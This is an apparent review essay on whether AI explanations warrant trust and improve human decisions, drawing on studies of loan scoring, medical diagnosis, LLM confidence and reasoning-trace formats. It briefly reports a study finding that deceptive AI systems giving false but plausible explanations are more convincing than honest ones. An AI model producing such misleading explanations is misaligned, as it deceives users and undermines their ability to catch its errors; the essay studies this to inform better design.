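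Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface, which often accompanies a good model because well-funded teams tend to build both. But if the loan officer trusts the tool because of its interface, someone could ruin the model without affecting her trust. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and an honest developer should want people to distrust a bad model. Jacovi and colleagues also argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust, because they have nothing to lose if the model is wrong.

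### A test that average trust can't pass

Following the definition, we can test whether trust is warranted by measuring it, making the model better or worse, and measuring it again. The more trust rises for a better model or falls for a worse one, the more of it is warranted. To test an explanation, we also need people who don't see it, since they may notice a bad model's mistakes anyway. Suppose the lender gives some loan officers the working formula and others a version with scrambled weights, and asks them to rate their trust in it from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

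| What the officers see | Trust in the working formula | Trust in the scrambled one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score only | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| The score and a reassuring paragraph | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| The score and each input's contribution | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The explanation's effect on warranted trust is the amount by which it widens the gap between the good and the bad system:

$$W = (T_{\text{good}} - T_{\text{bad}})_{\text{with}} - (T_{\text{good}} - T_{\text{bad}})_{\text{without}}$$

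The reassuring paragraph raises average trust by 1.5 points, but its *W* is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. The contributions don't change average trust, but their *W* is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, perhaps because officers can see that missed payments are raising people's scores. Someone who saw only the averages would choose the paragraph. A positive *W* doesn't guarantee that trust is at the right level, though. If officers rated their trust at 7 for the working formula and 5 for the scrambled one, *W* would be 1, but they would still trust the scrambled formula far too much.

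*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) comes closest to this experiment. People worked with a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time, and saw a faithful explanation, a random one or none. Explanations didn't raise stated trust in any of the classifiers. They lowered it for the best one and made no difference for the worst, so *W* was negative between those two. People did distrust the worst classifier, but they could notice that it was nearly always wrong without an explanation. Explanations seem to have been more useful with the middle classifier. For that one, the researchers also measured whether people changed their own labels after seeing the classifier's. By this measure, people showed the most trust with faithful explanations and the most mistrust with random ones.

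### Ninety studies and one correlation

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from the 1,305 that a search of three databases returned for 2017 to 2024. They found an average correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper. If every study had compared equal-sized groups with and without explanations, this correlation would mean that a random person with an explanation trusted the system more than a random person without one about 61% of the time.

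The interval is narrow because it only concerns the average. About 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Atf and Lewis report a variance of 0.009. If the spread is roughly normal, the true correlation in most settings is between about 0 and 0.4, so in some settings explainability has almost nothing to do with trust. Atf and Lewis describe one such setting in Vienna, where residents helped design a tool that showed them their carbon footprint. A detailed breakdown of the calculation did little for their trust, which came mostly from believing that researchers, not a company, had made the tool. In an earlier essay, Atf and Lewis also cite studies in which explanations left trust unchanged or lowered it.

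The correlation can also mean different things in different studies. In an experiment that randomly assigns explanations, it measures their effect. In a survey, it may only show that people who like a system rate everything about it highly, including its explanations. Atf and Lewis write that 30 of the studies used qualitative methods such as interviews, but they don't explain how these yielded a correlation. The paper has only 53 references, so readers can't look up all 90 studies. It also gives two quite different test statistics for what seems to be the same result. Because it concentrates on AI that doesn't generate text, it is weak evidence about chatbots.

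The analysis doesn't separate good systems from bad ones, so even a flawless estimate wouldn't show whether trust rises where it should. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust enforcement", which shows people selected information to make them trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which gives them everything relevant and lets them decide. Their definition of trust includes both, so the reassuring paragraph would count in favour of explainability. They advise designers to work on making systems trustworthy, even if trust doesn't follow immediately.

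### More words, more confidence

We can also run the test within a single model, since people should trust its right answers more than its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; journal version 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 301 people read questions along with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to its answer being right, which participants couldn't see.

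They compared people's confidence with the model's in two ways. Calibration is whether confidence matches how often the answers are right. To measure it, they sorted the judgements into bins *B<sub>m</sub>* by confidence and averaged the distance between confidence and accuracy over all *N* judgements:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

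This is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for perfect calibration. Discrimination here means how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They measured it by the AUC, the chance that a random right answer got a higher confidence rating than a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Someone who says 55% about every answer from a model that is right 55% of the time has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Saying 99% about every right answer and 95% about every wrong one gives perfect discrimination but poor calibration. The calibration gap and the discrimination gap are the differences in these measures between the model and the people reading its answers.

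| Whose confidence | GPT-3.5: ECE, AUC | PaLM 2: ECE, AUC | GPT-4o: ECE, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.10, 0.75 | 0.15, 0.75 | 0.14, 0.78 |
| People's, with the model's usual explanations | 0.26, 0.59 | 0.29, 0.60 | 0.17, 0.59 |
| People's, with wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15, 0.69 | 0.23, 0.65 | 0.11, 0.69 |

With the usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models had much better information about which were right. People also tended to be overconfident in the answers, but that finding depends partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. GPT-4o had been right on 85% of the larger set of trivia questions, where the same confidence from people would have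 been less excessive.

In a second experiment, the models expressed low, medium or high confidence in a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and least confident after bare statements. But the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, so the reasons made people more confident without helping them spot wrong answers. Most participants weren't experts, and an expert might check the reasons instead of relying on length. However, participants who thought they knew more about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

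The last row of the table comes from a simulation. The models' wording in the second experiment was unrelated to their actual confidence, so the researchers kept only the judgements where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when its confidence was at most 65% and "sure" when it was above 75%. They chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look slightly better than it is, but GPT-3.5's AUC still averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried. A larger reservation is that nobody used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so we don't know how people would respond to one over time. Matching the wording to the confidence also didn't make people's own answers to the exam questions more accurate, because people can know that the model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer.

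Newer models may express doubt differently from these older ones, but readers' preference for length is a human tendency and unlikely to have changed. In an older fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people with AI help reported an average confidence above 0.6 even when their judgements were wrong. Those who saw explanations were less confident than those who saw retrieved evidence, whether their judgements were right or wrong.

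### Empty and false explanations

If reasons can raise confidence without informing anyone, an explanation with no content might raise it too. "We refused you because your application did not meet our criteria" looks like an explanation but tells the applicant nothing. Researchers call such explanations placebic. In the 1970s, social psychologists found that people comply more readily with a request if it comes with a reason, even an uninformative one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of empty explanations in a program that recommends food. Thirty people in three groups got a real explanation, an empty one or none, and the empty ones produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference, and Eiband and colleagues claim only that empty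 explanations "may" have this effect.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes one study in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI, and another in which they raised trust only if people thought a human had written them. In the paper's own experiment, 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim US retirement benefits and then took a test without help. Those given real explanations made smaller errors than those given empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations. The experiment measured satisfaction rather than trust, but the ratings have the same weakness, since they don't distinguish real explanations from empty ones.

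People don't accept just any explanation, though. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, whatever accuracy they had seen. People's tendency to judge a system by how reasonable its explanation looks may explain both this finding and the other results. An empty sentence would give them nothing to object to, while a highlight on the wrong part of a picture would look like a mistake.

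This is a serious problem when a reasonable-looking explanation is false. Suppose the lender's model uses postcodes, and people in certain postcodes also have large debts. An explanation that cites only the debts could fit nearly every decision, and applicants would probably trust it more than the true one. The false explanation would then score higher on a trust questionnaire. The title of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a similar finding for deceptive systems. The random explanations in the classifier experiment did less harm, since people mistrusted the middle classifier most when it came with them. But a random explanation is much easier to spot than one designed to look right.

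### When people trust a good system too little

One reply is that trust is valuable in itself when people don't use a good system. Jacovi and colleagues accept that too little trust leads to disuse and too much to misuse. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) adds that people may need trust because explaining is difficult. For example, a loan officer who can't follow any explanation of a neural network still has to decide whether to use the network.

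Some evidence suggests that people underuse good advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju with 249 people, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have taken. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants usually accepted the model's answers to the exam questions. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

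It is less clear that explanations solve this problem. They lowered trust in the 97% classifier, and unconvincing ones made people underestimate a system's accuracy. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, reports that people trusted a trustworthy system less when it gave full explanations than when it gave none, possibly because the explanations were too long or complex. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. That is useful for a developer whose good system people are ignoring, but a complete test would also check whether the same explanations raise trust in a bad system.

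A good track record is another way to earn trust, and Jacovi and colleagues count such trust as warranted if the test cases resemble the ones the user will face. The lender could show its loan officers how often the formula had correctly predicted repayment for applicants like theirs. These figures wouldn't explain any individual decision, but they would get worse if someone scrambled the formula's weights. Officers who overrate their own judgement, as in the experiment Koch describes, would probably need to see their own record as well.

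## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer can understand the scoring tool's explanations and trust it for good reasons, yet decide no better than if she saw only its verdicts. Her results depend on which verdicts she accepts. Suppose that there are two possible answers for each applicant (he will repay or he won't), that the tool is right with probability *p*, and that she accepts its right answers at rate *a* and its wrong ones at rate *b*. When she rejects a wrong answer, only the right one is left, so

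$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

The difference *a* − *b* is her discrimination. It measures much the same ability as the AUC in the experiments on confidence, but it is based on what people do instead of how sure they say they are.

If an explanation makes her accept everything more readily, so that *a* and *b* both rise by *d*, her accuracy changes by *pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = *d*(2*p* − 1). It rises whenever the tool is right more than half the time, even though she is no better at spotting the tool's mistakes. The table shows four officers who work with a tool that is right 80% of the time.

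| How the officer responds to the tool | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no explanation | 85% | 55% | 30 points | 77% |
| Accepts everything 5 points more often | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 80% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80% |
| Accepts more right answers and fewer wrong ones | 90% | 45% | 45 points | 83% |

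The first officer overrules the tool in 21 cases out of 100. The tool was right in 12 of those cases, so her changes do more harm than good. The second officer scores three points higher than the first, which a study would report as an improvement, but this is no better than the 80% the tool scores alone. Only the last officer improves on the tool's score, by correcting 11 of its mistakes while changing 8 of its right answers to wrong ones.

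In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time, and a dashboard of explanations raised agreement with it by 12 points. If the extra agreement were spread evenly over right and wrong answers, it would raise accuracy by 12 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 4.8 points. The groups' accuracy differed by no more than about 5 points, so even the most accurate group may have done better only because it agreed with the AI more often.

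### Pooling the experiments

In a 2021 study, Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, which left room for each to make up for the other's mistakes. The advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In 2022, Schemmer and colleagues pooled experiments from nine articles and found that people made better decisions with an AI's answers and explanations than with no AI, but no better than with the answers alone.

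Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) measured human-AI synergy, which is the score of people and AI working together minus the score of whichever does better alone. For the first officer in the table, synergy is −3 points, assuming she would score below 80% unaided. Across 74 studies, average synergy was negative. It was positive where people alone outperformed the AI and negative where the AI outperformed people. Neither explanations nor information about the AI's confidence produced synergy. Advice can still help when synergy is negative. An officer who improves from 60% to 77% with a tool that scores 80% gains 17 points, though she scores 3 points below the tool.

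Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments from 27 articles to compare people who saw an AI's answers with explanations to people who saw only the answers and to people who had no AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, went back to the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and recorded whether participants received outcome feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case. Both analyses report effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

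| Comparison | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Haag: explained AI or no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Haag: explained AI or the AI's answers alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, leaving out studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Berger and colleagues: synergy with explanations but no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Berger and colleagues: synergy with explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

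Most of the benefit in Haag's analysis comes from having the AI's answers at all. The explanations add only 0.09 standard deviations, which would be 0.9 percentage points if people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people would gain as much by accepting its answers, right and wrong alike, 1.5 points more often. Haag pooled accuracy but not acceptance, so his result is compatible with explanations that don't help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

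Even this small gain may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Only the last two were statistically significant. Haag was also fairly lenient in rating a study as low-risk if its only fault was the lack of a plan published in advance. But the gain didn't depend on a few extreme results. When he removed the five most unusual ones, the estimate was 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared.

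### Whether people need to learn the outcome

Berger and colleagues argue that earlier experiments gave people no chance to learn when to believe the AI. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were correct. Feedback could teach an officer that the tool does badly on, say, self-employed applicants, and an explanation could draw her attention to the feature that matters. We would expect the difference between −0.31 and 0.30 if this were true. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

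Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations contribute to synergy only if people also get feedback that shows them how reliable the AI is, but the evidence for this is weak. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none randomly assigned it. Studies with feedback may also have used tasks at which people were better than the AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues had found to matter a great deal. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so it isn't clear that synergy was positive even in those studies. The conclusion is a good hypothesis for an experiment that randomises both explanations and feedback, which Berger and colleagues call for.

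Feedback may also be hard to provide outside the laboratory. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after months or years, and only if it approved the loan. An officer who wrongly refuses someone on the tool's advice will never find out about the mistake.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave participants feedback after every case, but the explanations still didn't help. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the predictions, and the others also read explanations that were neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

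Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The extremely persuasive explanations did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people found their exaggerated and manipulative language unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more.

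The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence. If people accepted both right and wrong predictions five percentage points more often, a model that is right 70% of the time would raise their accuracy by two points, and a study with 80 people per condition could easily miss that. The rise in reliance on wrong predictions is therefore the more worrying result, although it is exploratory. The experiment also only partly tests what Berger and colleagues propose. Everyone received feedback, so we can't tell what difference it made, and 20 cases may be too few for people to learn when a model fails.

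### Medical students choosing a drug

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the gains and losses from explanations easier to separate. In the study, 257 medical students in China worked through 15 cases each. For every case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and could then divide the points again. Accuracy was the share of points on the right drug, and students earned more money for higher accuracy. Half of the students received the advice alone, and half also received an explanation.

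When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the net effect was

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx +3.3 \text{ points}$$

The explanations helped on balance, mainly because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. The students had scored 61.7% on similar questions without help, so most of them had good reason to follow the AI. But no group's average accuracy exceeded 72.1%, and a student who always put all her points on the AI's choice would have expected to score 73.4%.

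The size of the gain is less certain than the calculation suggests. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated version of the paper on the same 3,855 decisions, reports effects of +4.3 and −4.6 points, which give a net gain of only 1.9 points. These figures also don't determine the students' discrimination exactly, because a student choosing among five drugs may reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

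The students' first choices reveal who gained and who lost.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations mostly helped students who had started with the wrong drug, and mostly hurt those who had started with the right one and then received wrong advice. Even without an explanation, these latter students moved most of their points off the right drug. A hospital that employs a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes is relying on the doctor to keep the right answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

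Khanna and colleagues think this happens because a language model can argue as fluently for a wrong drug as for a right one, while readers take a good argument as a sign that the answer is right. They estimated how accurate students thought the AI was from how far the students moved their points. When the AI was right and gave an explanation, students behaved as if it were right 88.2% of the time, about 15 percentage points too high. Without explanations, the figure was already 83.9%, so most of the excess came from the advice rather than the explanation.

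Khanna and colleagues also tested whether expressing uncertainty helps, by giving some students a single recommendation and others two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and 6.6 with the probabilities. They conclude that the probabilities made the harm worse, but the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, students who saw both probabilities and an explanation still put 11.6% of their points on the right drug, compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single recommendation and an explanation, perhaps because the second drug was sometimes the right one. When the AI was right, their accuracy was lower, at 91.7% compared with 95.6%.

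### Reasons for rejecting a proposal

People with experience and a real decision to make may not respond to explanations in the same way as participants in laboratory tasks. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real proposals for improving access to health care and made 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and the other 156 came from the wider community. One group worked without AI, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw both the recommendation and a written rationale.

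Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. Adding rationales increased compliance further, but the decisions were no better than with recommendations alone. Lane and colleagues found that evaluators complied more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, and suggest that the evaluators used coherence as a shortcut.

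The versions of this study differ on how well people did with the rationales. In the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI did better than the group without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the paper in which only the recommendations without rationales improved quality. In that version, the rationales led evaluators to reject substantially more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In both versions, adding rationales gave no benefit over the recommendation alone.

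"Quality" in this study means agreement with the expert panel, and nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded. An evaluator who backs an unconventional idea against the panel's judgement counts as wrong, even if the idea is good. The increase in wrong rejections is still a useful warning, because an organisation sees the outcomes of only the proposals it accepts and is unlikely to notice when it wrongly rejects one.

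### When the explanation and the answer part ways

An explanation can help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones only if something about the explanation tends to differ between the two. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with an AI that sometimes made mistakes in its answers and in its explanations. They received a text explanation, a visual one, both or neither. Explanations improved people's performance when a right answer came with a good explanation or a wrong answer came with a bad one. People did worse when a right answer came with an explanation full of errors, and a correct explanation of a wrong answer misled them into agreeing. Text explanations on their own led people to rely too much on the AI.

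An explanation can be factually correct even when the answer it explains is wrong. If the loan tool wrongly predicts that an applicant will default, its explanation can still correctly list his debts and his missed payment. Checking those facts against his file will only reassure the officer. To catch the error, she would have to notice something the explanation leaves out, such as a new job.

Misleading explanations can also harm decisions more than correct ones help. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive correct explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. Developers who add explanations therefore can't assume that the benefit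 of correct ones will offset the harm from misleading ones.

Experts may be harder to mislead than lay people. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025) reports experiments in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from pictures. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives figures from the version published in *Nature Medicine*. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, and its answer with an explanation from a language model lowered it by 21.1%. Physicians were better at resisting explanations that clashed with their own judgement, but the explanations didn't make them more accurate than the AI's answer alone. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.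 With explanations, physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right, which could be valuable if it affects when they ask for a second opinion.

### Examples instead of reasons

Some researchers think the problem lies with arguments and scores, and that people would do better with examples. An example-based explanation shows similar cases and what happened in them. Suppose the tool refuses an applicant with a score of −0.6, and the officer sees five earlier borrowers with about the same score. If four of them repaid, she has reason to doubt the refusal, and a list of the tool's weights would not have shown her that.

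Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared feature-based and example-based explanations in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*. Feature-based explanations increased over-reliance and did not improve decisions. With example-based explanations, people made better decisions, and people and AI together could outperform either alone.

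*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) reports a less favourable result from a study in which radiologists judged lung nodules with explanations that included prototypes, which are typical examples the model has learned. The explanations improved their accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, as other kinds of explanation do. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so the model seemed much less reliable than it was. The radiologists also worked from flat images instead of their usual three-dimensional scans, and this may have made them depend on the model more than usual.

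In the dermatology experiments, some participants saw pictures of similar skin conditions. The pictures helped lay people less than a language model's explanation did when the AI was right, and did less harm when it was wrong. They seem to have influenced people less in both cases, rather than helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Haag compared attributions, counterfactuals and examples across his 33 experiments and found no significant effect of explanation type on performance.

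The disagreement may be partly due to how the examples are chosen. If the loan officer sees the five borrowers with the most similar cases, their outcomes can contradict the tool. If the tool picks only borrowers who had similar scores and defaulted, the examples will support every refusal, including the wrong ones. Both designs count as example-based, so a meta-analysis that groups them together could well find no average effect even if one of them helps.

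### What a good decision would have been

All of these experiments compare people's decisions with other people's or with the AI's. Jessica Hullman, Ziyang Guo and colleagues argue that researchers should also compare them with the best decisions anyone could have made from the same information. In many studies, researchers can't calculate this rational benchmark.

Suppose 75 out of 100 loan applicants are salaried and 25 are self-employed. The tool is right about 70 of the salaried applicants but only 10 of the self-employed ones, for a total of 80. An officer who knows this should accept its answer for salaried applicants and reverse it for self-employed ones. She would then be right in 70 + 15 = 85 cases, so the benchmark is 85%. The first officer in the earlier table was right in 77 cases, 8 points below the benchmark.

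Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide such a shortfall into two parts. The officer accepted 79 of the tool's answers. If she had accepted all 75 for salaried applicants and 4 of the others, the best possible choice of 79, she would have been right in 84.2 cases on average. She therefore lost 0.8 points by accepting slightly too many answers and the other 7.2 by accepting the wrong ones. An explanation that changed only how often she agrees would leave most of the shortfall in place.

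The right acceptance rate also depends on what a person knows about the tool's errors. An officer who knows about the self-employed applicants should accept 75 answers. One who has no idea which answers are wrong should accept all 100, since the tool is right 80% of the time. If a study doesn't tell participants how accurate the AI is, or give them a way to find out where it fails, they can't know which policy is best. In *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful* (2025), Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that many experiments on AI advice leave out such information. Participants in these studies may still follow wrong answers, which matters to the people affected, but researchers can't conclude that the participants reasoned badly. The criticism also strengthens the case for feedback, which is one way for people to learn how accurate the AI is and where it fails.

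A benchmark also needs a rule for how much each kind of mistake matters. If a repaid loan earns the lender 1,000 and a default costs it 5,000, then approving an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying loses 200 on average. The loan officer should refuse him, even though he will probably repay. But in a study that counts only correct predictions, overruling the tool's approval would count as a mistake. The evaluators at MIT Solve may have faced the opposite situation, since passing a weak proposal on to the next round probably does less harm than rejecting a strong one.

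Khanna and colleagues came closer to this standard than most. They paid students by a rule that rewards honest probabilities, and they calculated how far a rational student should have moved her points. But their calculation treats the AI as 73% accurate on every question. A student who correctly sensed which questions the AI was better at would have had reason to move her points further on those, and they would have counted this as over-reliance.

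## Designing explanations that help people catch errors

Most explanations do little to help people catch an AI's mistakes. For example, a list of weights looks much the same whether the loan tool's verdict is right or wrong. Several research groups have therefore tried to design explanations that make mistakes easier to notice.

### Answers that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In the paper's example, an AI answers that there is a way through a maze and marks the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can trace the marked one and see whether it crosses a wall. The check has limits, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't rule out another way through, and an AI that answers that there is no way through has no path to mark.

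On this view, it hardly matters for the decision whether the explanation is faithful. Even if the AI guessed that the maze had an exit and found the path afterwards, the path would prove the answer just as well. By contrast, the loan tool's list of contributions can be perfectly faithful without letting the officer verify that the applicant will default.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation made the answer verifiable in five of these, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. None of the other 24 tasks clearly shows an explanation producing such a gain. In three of them, people and AI did do better together, but this also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Such a neat pattern is suspect because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable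 when the results were already public.

### The cost of checking

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the price of a mistake. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an AI is right with probability *p*, a mistake costs the user as much as *L* minutes of work, doing the task herself takes *c* minutes and checking the explanation takes *k*. If checking reveals every mistake, and she then has to do the task herself, her expected costs are

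$$\text{relying} = (1-p)L, \qquad \text{checking} = k + (1-p)c, \qquad \text{doing it herself} = c$$

The table assumes that the AI is right 80% of the time and gives all costs in minutes.

| Doing the task | Checking the explanation | A mistake | Cheapest without explanation | Cheapest with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 20 | Do the task (3.0) | Check (1.6) |
| 8 | 1 | 20 | Rely (4.0) | Check (2.6) |
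| 8 | 3 | 20 | Rely (4.0) | Rely (4.0) |
| 8 | 3 | 30 | Rely (6.0) | Check (4.6) |

With the easy task, the explanation saves her time but doesn't help her catch more mistakes, because she would have done the task herself anyway. With the harder task, it leads her to check an answer she would otherwise have accepted. If checking the explanation takes three minutes, she goes back to accepting the answer unchecked, unless mistakes become more serious.

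In five maze experiments with a simulated AI, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested when explanations reduce over-reliance. Explanations reduced it when the mazes were harder but not when they were easy, and explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. Over-reliance also fell when a right answer earned people more money. The researchers think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, adding up an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal is hardly easier than estimating the calories of the whole meal.

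Mazes are close to an ideal case for catching errors, because anyone can see a mistake in the marked path. A loan officer can't check a prediction about repayment this way, however much the lender pays her for being right.

### How a reasoning trace is laid out

A reasoning trace may let people check an answer step by step, but its layout can make this easier or harder. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats with 50 participants. They took arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error in some of the solutions. Participants had to identify the step with the error or say there was none.

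| Format | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| One of several sampled traces, with the level of agreement | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| General template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

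Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check better with plain traces. This holds for the plan, the most popular format, but less so for the subproblems, which were as popular as the plain trace and almost as good for finding errors.

Each participant judged only one solution per format, and only some of these contained an error, so the percentages are rough. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% fit 2 cases out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% is harder to explain by chance, although the results include no significance tests. The errors also differed between formats, because the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats. Still, a developer choosing a layout should test whether people can find errors in it, not just ask which one they like.

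### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's quick agreement with an AI, for instance by making them wait for its explanation or give their own answer before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice and found that people accepted fewer incorrect predictions. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people in that study also accepted fewer correct ones, and that they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

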